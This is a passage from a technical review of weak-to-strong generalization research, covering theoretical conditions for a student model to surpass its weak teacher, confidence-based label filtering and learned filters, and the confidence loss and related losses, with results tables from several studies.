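where the gap is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the ceiling model, and $y$ is the list of correct labels for the $n$ training examples. The matrix $P_w$ keeps the part of $y$ that the teacher's main features can express, so $I - P_w$ leaves the part they miss. $P_s$ then keeps whatever the student's main features could have expressed of that missing part.

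The student loses exactly the part of the task that it could learn and the teacher could not, because the weak labels lack that part and the student has the features to reproduce the resulting errors. It can't reproduce errors that its main features do not express, at least on new examples.

In the paper's toy example, the correct label $y$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The student has a feature equal to $y$, while the teacher's feature mixes $y$ with unrelated noise and gets 60% of its variance from $y$. The teacher's best prediction is a shrunken version of $y$ plus some noise. Its mean squared error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from the shrinkage and 0.24 from the noise. The student copies the shrinkage because it can express a smaller multiple of $y$, but it has no general feature for the noise, so its error on new examples is only the 0.16 from shrinkage.

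In this example the student fits the weak labels almost perfectly. It has so many weak, random features that it can memorise the noise on every training example, but what it memorises has almost no effect on its predictions for new examples. This is the benign overfitting mentioned earlier. The misfit therefore has to be measured on new examples, because it is nearly zero on the training data. On new examples it is 0.24, which equals the student's gain.

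These results all give conditions that are sufficient for a gain or that bound the student's error. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives a condition that is also necessary, for networks whose first layer is random and fixed. It breaks the true function into components of increasing degree. In two of the regimes it analyses, weak-to-strong generalisation occurs if and only if the components above a certain degree are negligible compared with the teacher's error. So far, conditions this exact are available only for networks much simpler than a language model.

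### When the student can express the teacher's errors

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are much less optimistic about direct training. They model the strong model as a mixture of behaviours, or latent concepts, one of which is the behaviour that the researchers want. The teacher shows the right concept but executes it badly. In their running example, the desired concept is talking like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the teacher answers in a pirate's voice that it was John Wayne. (It was Paul Newman.)

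In the mathematical version, direct training fits a linear function to the weak labels while holding it somewhat close to the original model, with a strength $\eta$. If $b_w^2$ and $b_s^2$ are the squared biases of the teacher and the original strong model, then

$$\text{student error} \ge \frac{b_w^2 + \eta^2\, b_s^2}{(1+\eta)^2}$$

With $\eta = 0$, the student's error is at least as large as the teacher's bias. With a very large $\eta$, the student barely changes and keeps its initial bias. An intermediate value can average the two errors and may beat both models, but no number of weak labels will bring the error to zero. If the teacher's errors are random instead of biased, this lower bound disappears at $\eta = 0$, and more data is enough to bring the student's error toward zero.

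This result is consistent with that of Charikar and colleagues. Here the teacher's biased function is linear in the same inputs, so the student can copy it exactly. The misfit at $\eta = 0$ is then zero apart from sampling error, so the misfit inequality would not guarantee a gain either. The two results rest on different assumptions, and neither proof can show which better describes large language models.

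Somerstep and colleagues propose refining the labels before training on them. They put several weakly labelled examples into the strong model's prompt, ask it to answer a new question in the same way, and finetune it on these answers. The weak labels then only have to be good enough for the strong model to identify the right concept. In their theoretical model, the chance of picking a wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, even if the examples contain errors. The proof assumes that the desired concept is already among the strong model's behaviours, and that the teacher's errors do not favour a competing one. Concentrated errors could easily violate the second assumption.

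The experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as students and GPT-4o as the grader. In the pirate task, direct training taught the style but made the content much worse than the untrained student's. Refinement kept most of the content. On two sets of mathematics problems, direct training failed to improve GPT-3.5-Turbo and often harmed it, while refinement improved it. The gains for GPT-4o-mini were small. These students were already instruction-tuned and could do the tasks well, so poor labels could reduce their performance more than that of a base model that hasn't yet learned to do the tasks.

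*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also finds a limit set by the teacher. In its model, training on weak labels brings out the desired feature in the student and preserves the student's knowledge of other tasks, which the specialised teacher lacks. However, the student's error in learning that feature cannot fall below a floor that depends on the teacher's errors and on how concentrated the student's text distribution is on the task. The second factor could explain why the extra round of training on conversation text helped with reward modelling in Burns and colleagues' experiments. In this analysis, the student's advantage over the teacher is largely its knowledge of other tasks, which PGR on the labelled task would not measure.

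### Which conditions can be checked without correct labels?

A human supervisor of a superhuman model would want to know in advance whether these conditions hold. The supervisor could check part of each theory using only the models' predictions or features, but checking another part requires the correct labels.

| Theory | Can be measured without correct labels | Needs correct labels or has to be assumed |
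|---|---|---|
| Misfit inequality | The misfit, on fresh inputs | Whether the student can represent the truth; the teacher's error |
| Label correction and coverage expansion | Whether the student answers neighbouring inputs consistently | Which labels are wrong, and so whether they have correctly labelled neighbours |
| Representation gap | The overlap between what the teacher misses and what the student can express | How well the student would do with correct labels |
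| Latent concepts | Whether the student's refined answers agree with each other | Whether they express the intended concept |

The representation gap comes closest to a practical test. Xue and colleagues replace the formula above with the size of $P_s(I - P_w)$ alone, which removes the correct labels from the calculation and in effect assumes the worst possible task. They kept the student fixed and varied the teacher, using 150 small models for molecules and 50 language models for text. In the most realistic experiment, 28 smaller language models taught Qwen-7B, with full finetuning on three datasets. The measure correlated strongly with the student's final error, including among smaller teachers, where teacher size predicted that error poorly. It can therefore help researchers choose between teachers, but it does not give the student's accuracy. Researchers also have to choose two settings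 to compute it.

Charikar and colleagues also suggest choosing the teacher whose error is smallest after subtracting the misfit. This rule picked the best of eight teachers on two of three molecular datasets. On the third, the chosen teacher's student had an error of 5.0, while the best student's was 3.8. The rule also requires knowing the teacher's true error, so a supervisor without correct labels could not use it. On some datasets, the teacher's error minus the misfit was negative. A squared error cannot be negative, so the extra terms in the theorem were not small.

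The misfit alone can be misleading. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, making the one with the better representation the teacher, the misfit matched how much worse the student did than its teacher. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the data for learning the representations from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250. The larger network then learned the worse representation, and its disagreements with the smaller one were mostly mistakes. Someone who saw only the two models' predictions could not tell this from a success.

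## Does it help to keep only the labels the weak model is confident about?

Keeping only the confident labels sometimes helps, but often less than one might expect. If wrong labels mislead the student, it should help to train only on the labels most likely to be right, and the teacher's confidence is the easiest way to estimate which those are. In the original study, filtering by confidence helped only when the weak labels were very poor. Filtering helped more in later studies, mostly because they replaced the teacher's probability with a better score, but the best of those scores needed some correct labels.

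### How confidence filtering works

Confidence filtering adds one stage between labelling the data and training the student.

1. The weak teacher labels every example, as in direct training.
2. Researchers give each label a confidence score. If the soft label gives "true" a probability of $q$, the score is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$.
3. They rank the examples labelled "true" by this score and keep the top share, say 10%. They do the same for the examples labelled "false".
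4. They finetune the student on what remains and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

Ranking the two classes separately keeps the training set balanced. If the teacher were generally more confident in its "false" labels, a single ranking might leave the student with hardly any examples labelled "true".

When the teacher writes out an answer, researchers need another score. One option is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. Another is consistency: Shi and colleagues sampled ten worked solutions to each mathematics problem and used the share that reached the most common answer. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, reworded each question or reordered its answer options, then kept the half of the questions on which the teacher's answers varied least. (Confidence can also set the order of the training examples,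 as in a curriculum that AI agents later found.)

### What the method assumes

The first assumption is that more confident labels are more often right. The filter uses only the ranking of labels by confidence, so overconfidence does no harm if the teacher's ranking is good. If the teacher is also calibrated, a supervisor can use its average confidence on the kept labels to estimate their purity, the share that are correct.

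The method also assumes that the teacher makes few confident errors. Filtering removes the labels the teacher is unsure about, whose errors are probably closer to random, and a student can average away random errors anyway. It keeps the confident errors, such as a long false answer marked as true with a probability of 0.97, which are more likely to follow a pattern that the student can learn.

Purity therefore doesn't determine how useful a set of labels is. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes a similar point about choosing between teachers, for linear students and squared error. In one example, the teachers' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the student's features can express the teachers' largest errors. Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data cannot always show which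 teacher is better for the student, though a limited number of correct labels can.

The examples a weak teacher is confident about are mostly easy, so confidence filtering assumes that the student can learn to handle hard examples by training on easy ones.

### Purity against quantity

Here is an invented example. A teacher labels 10,000 yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy, and its 2,000 most confident labels are 90% accurate.

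| Labels | Number | Right | Wrong | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Kept by the filter | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Discarded | 8,000 | 5,200 | 2,800 | 65% |

The filter discards 5,200 correct labels to remove 2,800 wrong ones. If the errors are random, $n$ labels with an error rate of $e$ are worth very roughly $n(1-2e)^2$ correct labels. By that measure, the full set is worth $10{,}000 \times 0.4^2 = 1{,}600$ correct labels and the filtered set $2{,}000 \times 0.8^2 = 1{,}280$. Filtering therefore makes the training set worse here, and the 2,000 labels would have to be about 95% accurate to match the full set.

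The result differs if the errors follow a pattern and the student learns all of it. More labels of the same kind would then leave the student at about 70% accuracy. The filtered set would get it to about 90% on questions like those the filter kept, but its accuracy on the other questions would depend on how well it generalised from easy to hard questions.

Soft labels make filtering less necessary, because they already give the teacher's guesses less influence than its confident answers.

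### Early results

Burns and colleagues kept the most confident 5% to 20% of weak labels in each class. The labels were usually well calibrated, so the first assumption held reasonably well. But on both the language tasks and chess, filtering helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. These experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned, but the results fit the arithmetic above, since a filter has to throw away more correct labels when the labels are better to begin with.

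An earlier study, *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022), had more encouraging results, improving accuracy by up to 19 percentage points by training on fewer weak labels. It selected labels with the cut statistic, which favours examples whose nearest neighbours in a pretrained model's features have the same label. This can exclude a wrong label even when the teacher is confident in it, provided that the neighbours are labelled correctly.

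Guo and Yang compared their filter with direct training on four pairs of open models and four datasets. With equal amounts of training data, the filter did better in 14 of the 16 comparisons, practically tied in one and did worse in one. The largest gains came on a set of ethics questions, where every directly trained student was less accurate than its teacher. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 student, for example, scored 60.5% after direct training and 80.4% with the filter, while its teacher scored 79.0%. On the other three datasets, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 5.5. Filtering may have helped more here because these students learned from written answers, which do not preserve the teacher's uncertainty as soft labels do.

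### Do easy examples teach the hard ones?

Shi and colleagues found that the weak labels that passed a stricter filter were more accurate, but their questions were easier. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as they raised the threshold. The share of problems on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student's accuracy first rose and then fell, even though the labels kept getting more accurate.

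Burns and colleagues had studied the effect of easy examples separately, using correct labels. Chess puzzles on the website Lichess have a difficulty rating based on how often people solve them. The researchers trained models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models did well on average and improved on puzzles somewhat harder than any in their training data, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, however, they did no better than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Training on easy puzzles can therefore produce a good average score without improving performance on the hard ones, where a human supervisor would most need help.

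On language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined an example's difficulty by the size of model needed to answer it reliably. They again trained on correct labels and kept the number of examples constant. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, although large models often did well after training only on easy ones.

Other researchers disagree about how far this generalisation extends. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that models with up to 70 billion parameters often did as well on hard questions after training on easy ones as after training on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college level. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divides six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and finds that generalisation weakens considerably as the gap between training and test difficulty grows,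 whether the test questions are harder or easier than the training questions.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of test. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a mathematics model trained only on easy problems did better on hard problems than one trained on everything. It did worse on the full range of problems, which the paper attributes to the greater variety in the complete training set. A filter is probably safest when the examples it discards are only a little harder than the ones it keeps, but a supervisor who can't answer the hard ones has no direct way to check how much harder they are.

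### Seven ways to choose the labels

*Trust Functions* has the most detailed comparison of filters. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried these ways of choosing which weak labels to train on:

- random selection, with no filter;
- the teacher's probability for its own answer;
- the same probability after adding five worked examples to the prompt;
- the teacher's stated confidence, obtained by asking how sure it is;
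- agreement between two weak teachers;
- the score from a public reward model or answer checker;
- a learned filter.

The learned filter is a small neural network that uses the teacher's internal activations at the last token of an answer to predict whether the answer is right. Researchers train it on the teacher's responses to questions with known answers. For multiple-choice questions, they trained it on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, and applied it to five other benchmarks. For chess, they trained it on some puzzles and applied it to others from the same collection.

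Every method had to choose the same number of examples. This was the number of questions the teacher answered correctly on the multiple-choice benchmarks, up to a limit of 2,000, and 50,000 puzzles in chess. The comparison therefore measures how much choosing better labels helps when the number of labels is fixed. It does not show whether training on a filtered set beats training directly on all the weak labels, because the random baseline also leaves most of them out when the pool is large.

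The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the multiple-choice benchmarks for three of the eight students. The teachers were the smallest models in each family.

| How the labels were chosen | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.8 | 72.0 | 79.4 |
| Random selection | 74.7 | 78.5 | 86.0 |
| Teacher's probability | 75.1 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| Probability with five examples | 77.9 | 79.4 | 86.5 |
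| Agreement of two teachers | 76.7 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| Reward model | 78.4 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| Learned filter | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 |
| Correct labels | 81.2 | 80.6 | 87.0 |

Filtering by the teacher's probability made almost no difference. It beat random selection by at most 0.4 points and was slightly worse for two of the eight students. Filtering worked better for every student, by 0.1 to 2.8 points, when the researchers added five worked examples to the prompt, so part of the problem was how they had measured confidence. The learned filter did best for seven of the eight students. Compared with training on correct labels, it made no statistically significant difference for five students, and was better for one and worse for two.

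However, the averages may overstate how well the learned filter works. It separated the teacher's right and wrong answers almost perfectly on the training questions of ARC and OpenBookQA, which is suspicious because the Qwen3 teacher reached only 47.8% on OpenBookQA even after training on correct labels. The filter may have been trained on some of the same questions. MMLU's auxiliary training set, which has about 100,000 questions, includes questions from both ARC and OpenBookQA, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues report using about the same amount of MMLU data.

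The other two benchmarks, SciQ and SocialIQA, are probably a fairer test, and the filter was much less accurate on them. It still beat random selection for all eight students on both, but only by 0.2 to 2.5 points. It beat the probability score with five examples in 11 of the 16 comparisons, mostly by less than a point. Most of the large gain for OLMo2-13B came from OpenBookQA, where training on random weak labels lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%.

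The chess results don't have this problem, because the researchers trained and tested on separate puzzles. The weak labels were also much worse, since both teachers got most of the puzzles wrong.

| How the labels were chosen | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 38.3 | 27.0 | 38.1 |
| Teacher's probability | 40.7 | 36.9 | 37.5 |
| Teacher's stated confidence | 38.7 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
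| Learned filter | 41.5 | 35.4 | 44.1 |
| Correct labels | 54.5 | 36.3 | 39.9 |

Here, selecting labels by the teacher's probability worked better than selecting them at random for seven of the eight students, by almost 10 points in one case. This agrees with Burns and colleagues' finding that filtering helps when labels are very poor. Asking the teacher how sure it was worked less well, and for four of the five Qwen3 students it was worse than random selection.

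Four students did better when trained on the labels the learned filter kept than when trained on correct labels, and two did much worse. Label accuracy can't explain the difference, since 93% of the labels kept from the OLMo2 teacher were correct, compared with 95% from the Qwen3 teacher.

In mathematics, the researchers trained students by reinforcement learning, using the chosen answers to determine rewards. Qwen3 students did well even with random weak labels. Earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve in such training even when the rewards are spurious, so their results are weak evidence for any filter. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a Llama student and a small Gemma teacher. The student solved 45.8% of the test problems before training. Training on randomly selected labels lowered this to 43.0%, selecting by the teacher's probability lowered it to 41.3%,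 and selecting by the teacher's stated confidence lowered it to 44.2%. The learned filter raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% reached with correct labels.

### Why the learned filter helps, and what it costs

The learned filter tended to select easier chess puzzles, so the students might have benefited from easier training data as well as from more accurate labels. To test this, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the filtered set but without its higher label accuracy. They also trained students on the filtered puzzles with correct labels instead of the teacher's moves.

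| Training set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Same difficulty as the filtered set, weak labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered puzzles, correct labels | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random puzzles, correct labels | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

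Easier puzzles account for most of the gain for the smallest student in the table and about a third of it for the 4-billion-parameter student. For the two larger students, training on equally easy puzzles without the higher purity lowered accuracy.

On the filtered puzzles, replacing the weak model's labels with correct ones made little difference, partly because it changed fewer than 5% of the moves. Some of the "wrong" moves were also good, and the chess engine Stockfish often rated them above the official solution. The choice of puzzles did matter for the largest student, which scored 43.6% after training on the filter's puzzles and 39.9% after training on random ones, with correct labels in both cases. Something other than their difficulty rating made the filter's puzzles better training examples for that student.

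The learned filter's main drawback is that it needs labelled data. In chess, it scored a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time with 100 labelled examples, 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000, where guessing gives 50%. But the student's own training set has 50,000 examples, so anyone with that many correct chess labels could train the student on them directly. A filter trained on chess did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, at 56%, so the labelled data have to come from a task of the same form.

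Researchers also have to decide how many labels to keep. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 3,000 additional labelled puzzles to choose a confidence cutoff that should leave fewer than 10% of the kept labels wrong. It kept about 16% of the pool, and the actual error rate was below 10%. However, the statistical guarantee applies only to a single cutoff chosen in advance. The researchers had tried thousands, and no cutoff passed once they corrected for this.

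### Replacing doubtful labels instead of discarding them

Filtering out hard questions prevents the student from learning from them. Shi and colleagues recover some of those questions by relabelling them. They first train the student on the teacher's consistent answers, then have it answer the discarded questions. Finally, they train a fresh copy of the strong model on the consistent answers from both teacher and student.

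With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and a 70-billion-parameter student, direct training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, reached 75.2% accuracy. The first filter raised this to 80.3%, and relabelling raised it to 81.5%. The gains look larger as PGRs (0.07, 0.99 and 1.21) because the teacher and ceiling were less than 6 points apart. The second filter was necessary, since accuracy fell or stayed the same when the researchers added all of the student's answers without checking their consistency. The best cutoff also varied a lot between tasks, and choosing it from test results would require correct answers.

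In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues choose labels based on whether the student can answer the question, regardless of the teacher's confidence. They use labelled questions from a different dataset to train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. When the predicted probability is above 0.8, they replace the weak label with the student's own answer. Otherwise they keep the weak label but adjust it slightly towards the labels of similar questions. This method keeps every question, and it corrects a confident error by the teacher if the student correctly predicts that it can answer the question.

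With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, PGR rose from 0.45 to 0.71 on SciQ, from 0.18 to 0.41 on BoolQ and from 0.21 to 0.45 on CosmosQA. With the much weaker GPT-2 as teacher, the gains were 0.19, 0.11 and 0.14.

A good part of this comes from the labelled questions themselves. Lang and colleagues also trained a student to predict what it knew, but did not use those predictions to choose labels. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of the other students.

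| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Extra labelled questions, no selection | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Full selective method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The extra questions alone produced about three quarters of the gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a bit over a third on CosmosQA. *Trust Functions* has no comparable test of a student trained on the labelled data used to build the filter, so those labels may account for part of its results too.

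The student's judgement of its own knowledge also transferred unevenly. After training on science questions from ARC, the student ranked a question it could answer above one it couldn't 89% of the time on SciQ, another science dataset, and about 80% of the time on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K, it did so 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

### When a few correct labels are affordable

Since the best filters need correct labels, it might be better to buy some for the task itself. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice using hypothetical prices of \$1 for a correct label and \$0.10 for a weak one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 student on weak labels first and correct labels second, and varied how much of the budget went to each.

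On average across five language tasks, the best split between weak and correct labels depended on the budget. With \$64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels, because the few correct labels that money could buy would have taught the student very little. With \$256 to \$512, a mixture worked best. From \$1,024 upwards, weak labels were not worth buying, even at a tenth of the price of correct ones.

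Larger students needed fewer labels. On MMLU, 256 to 1,024 correctly labelled examples elicited most of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's ability, but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. If this also holds for weak labels, discarding many of them should hurt a stronger student's performance less, and the accuracy of the remaining labels should matter more as students improve.

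Mallen and Belrose also tested a method that is close to the reverse of confidence filtering. They trained the student on weak labels, then bought correct labels for the examples it was least certain about. With a budget of about \$257, this method reached 79% accuracy, compared with 77% when they chose the examples at random, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs.

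## Can the student be trained to trust its own predictions over the weak labels?

The confidence loss relies on the student's confidence, unlike confidence filtering, which uses the teacher's confidence to pick out good labels. This loss keeps all the weak labels but mixes each one with the student's current answer, so training can strengthen an answer that the teacher disagrees with. In the original study, it was by far the best method on language tasks for very large students. Later tests on smaller open models found modest gains on some datasets and worse results on others.

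### How the confidence loss works

As before, $q$ is the probability that the teacher's soft label gives to "true", and $p$ is the student's. Direct training pulls $p$ towards $q$, while the confidence loss pulls it towards a different target:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,r$$

- $r$ is the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. It equals 1 if $p$ is above a threshold. Burns and colleagues reset the threshold for every batch (the group of examples the model processes before each update) so that exactly half of the batch counts as true.
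- $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's answer. It starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the teacher gives "true" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.6, and 0.6 is in the upper half of the batch, so $r = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$. Direct training would have pulled the student's probability down from 0.6 towards 0.3, but the confidence loss pulls it up. If the teacher had given "true" a probability of 0.9, the target would have been 0.975.

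Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the weak label can no longer move the target to the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's prediction, however confident the teacher is. The target is at least 0.5 when $r = 1$ and at most 0.5 when $r = 0$. With a final $\alpha$ of 0.75, this point comes about 13% of the way through training. Before then, a confident label can still outweigh the student's prediction. At $\alpha = 0.25$, for example, any label below 1/3 puts the target under 0.5 even if the student predicts "true".

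After that point, the weak labels still affect the size of the update from each example, and training on other questions may change the student's answer to a given one. But the teacher has most of its influence on the student's answers early in training.

### What it assumes

The first assumption is that the student's early predictions are mostly right. The student's rounded prediction decides which side of 0.5 the target falls on, so the share of targets on the correct side equals the student's accuracy at that moment. If the teacher is 70% accurate, a student that is already 78% accurate trains on better targets than the weak labels, while one that is only 62% accurate trains on worse targets, and the loss makes it more confident in its mistakes. The method therefore needs a student that becomes more accurate than its teacher within roughly the first fifth of training.

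The method also assumes that researchers know the class balance. The half-and-half threshold stops the student from drifting towards calling everything true, but it produces wrong targets if the classes are uneven. If only 20 of 100 examples are true, the threshold still rounds 50 up to 1. Even if the student ranks every true example above every false one, 30 of those 50 are false, so 30% of all the examples get a wrong target. With $\alpha = 0.75$ and a confident, correct weak label of 0.05, the target for such an example is 0.76. Mistakes in the student's ranking can raise the share of wrong targets above 30%.

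The problem is milder on balanced datasets but still occurs, because a random batch of 32 rarely contains exactly 16 true examples. On average, about two examples per batch end up on the wrong side of the threshold even if the student ranks them all correctly. These errors are fairly random and probably do little harm.

Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets beforehand, so a half-and-half split was the right choice. For uneven classes, they recommend estimating the split from the weak labels, which only helps if the teacher gets the overall proportion about right. Balancing the student's predictions made little difference for most models and datasets, though it helped significantly in a few cases. Simpler losses that reward confidence did badly when the classes were highly uneven or the predictions weren't balanced. This could matter, for example, in a monitor for dangerous behaviour,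 where nearly all examples would be harmless and nobody would know the exact share.

The balancing is also practical only when there are few possible answers. Jeon and colleagues left the confidence loss out of their experiments on aligning generated text because the teacher's and student's outputs did not match up as the formula requires.

### The 2023 results

The confidence loss raised median PGR on the 22 language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest teacher supervised the largest student. A GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher came close to GPT-3.5's performance. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap even with the smallest teachers.

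Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with direct training. The loss also helped little or did harm when teacher and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. This is roughly what one would expect if the student has to overtake its teacher early. The largest students also used a higher $\alpha$, which could explain part of the difference between large and small students.

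Other measurements suggest that the confidence loss worked for the intended reason. Students agreed with their teachers less, mainly because they copied fewer of the teachers' errors. In a few cases, students matched the correct answers more often than the weak labels they were trained on. Students also overfit less. For large gaps between teacher and student, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training would have added 0.15 to PGR with direct training, but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

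The method did much worse in the experiment where every prompt contained the teacher's answer. Average PGR fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, compared with 0.002 for direct training. Results varied widely between tasks, and on several the student still made real gains. On the rest, the student had probably learned to repeat the teacher's answer before $\alpha$ became large, so its own predictions were by then the same as the teacher's.

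Burns and colleagues also tried simpler versions of the main loss. One penalises the student for probabilities near 0.5, and another penalises the entropy of its prediction, a standard measure of uncertainty. Both helped when they trained only a linear probe, but with full finetuning they generally did worse than the main loss.

The *product loss* multiplies the teacher's and student's probabilities for each answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a weak label of 0.3 and a student at 0.6, the target is

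$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.39$$

so the teacher's view prevails. If the student is at 0.9, the target becomes 0.79 and the student's view prevails. This seems more sensible than rounding, because a student that barely leans one way doesn't override a teacher that leans the other way more strongly. It also needs no threshold, and Burns and colleagues thought that it might work for generated text. In preliminary tests, it beat direct training on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the main confidence loss.

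### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss in 2024 with its 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and 8-billion-parameter student. The student did better with the confidence loss than with plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 informative datasets. If the two losses were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Tests that take the size of the differences into account gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the shortfalls on the remaining datasets must have been fairly large compared with the typical gain.

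EleutherAI measured how well each model ranks true examples above false ones, instead of its accuracy. This measure doesn't depend on the cutoff between "true" and "false", so it wouldn't show any benefit that comes from the confidence loss improving the cutoff.

The weak result is consistent with the 2023 study, in which students of similar size also gained little. EleutherAI roughly estimates that its student corresponds to 1/60,000 of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

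The other modifications had even less success:

- *Entropy loss.* This replaces the student's rounded prediction with its actual probability, which amounts to a penalty on uncertainty. A student at 0.6 then gets a much weaker push towards certainty than with rounding.
- *Confidence window.* The student trains only on examples it is still unsure about, so weak labels cannot overturn an answer it is already confident in.
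- *Strong-to-strong training.* The trained student relabels its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trains on the new labels. EleutherAI did this twice.
- *Probes.* A simple classifier learns the weak labels from the student's internal activations. Researchers then use its predictions directly, train the student on them, or drop the 10% of weak labels it disagrees with most.

The first three produced no consistent improvement. The probes sometimes beat the ordinary student but did poorly on many datasets, and no choice of layer or settings clearly fixed this. All four rely more heavily on what the strong model already represents, which helps only if the intended answer is prominent in those representations. EleutherAI points out that after many rounds of strong-to-strong training, the student might settle on whatever rule is most natural for it, regardless of the original task.

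### Tests in 2025

Lang and colleagues compared several losses using their 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. The table gives the PGR for each of their two teachers.

| Loss | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
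| Product loss | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Reverse KL | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The confidence loss improved four of the six results, left one about the same and made one clearly worse. The one it made worse was BoolQ with the GPT-2 teacher, where the student scored 62.2%, below its teacher's 64.9%. Direct training had barely helped this student on BoolQ but had helped it a lot on SciQ, where the confidence loss worked well. So on BoolQ the student's own predictions were probably no better than the weak labels when the loss began to use them.

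The adaptive version, originally designed for image models, adjusts the balance between the teacher and the student during training. It did worse than direct training in four of the six cases. The product loss did about as well as the main confidence loss, which is better than it did in the original study.

Reverse KL was the only loss that beat direct training every time, although some of the gains were tiny. It minimises KL(student‖teacher), the same divergence that the student has to minimise in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's version of the misfit inequality. It doesn't replace the weak label. For a single example, the penalty is still smallest when the student matches the teacher, but a student that is already confident feels less pressure to give way. If we measure the push on the student's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the two methods give

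$$\text{direct: } p - q \qquad\quad \text{reverse KL: } p(1-p)\left(\log\tfrac{p}{1-p} - \log\tfrac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

With a weak label of 0.3 and an undecided student at 0.5, the push is about the same, 0.20 for direct training and 0.21 for reverse KL. With a student at 0.95, it is 0.65 for direct training and only 0.18 for reverse KL. This protects confident answers without rounding them or assuming anything about the class balance. (Jensen–Shannon is a related measure that treats teacher and student symmetrically.)

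A loss in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) combines ordinary cross-entropy with a reversed form that swaps the teacher's and student's probabilities. Unlike in the original confidence loss, the mix for each label depends on the teacher's confidence, which on yes-or-no tasks is the distance of its soft label from 0.5.

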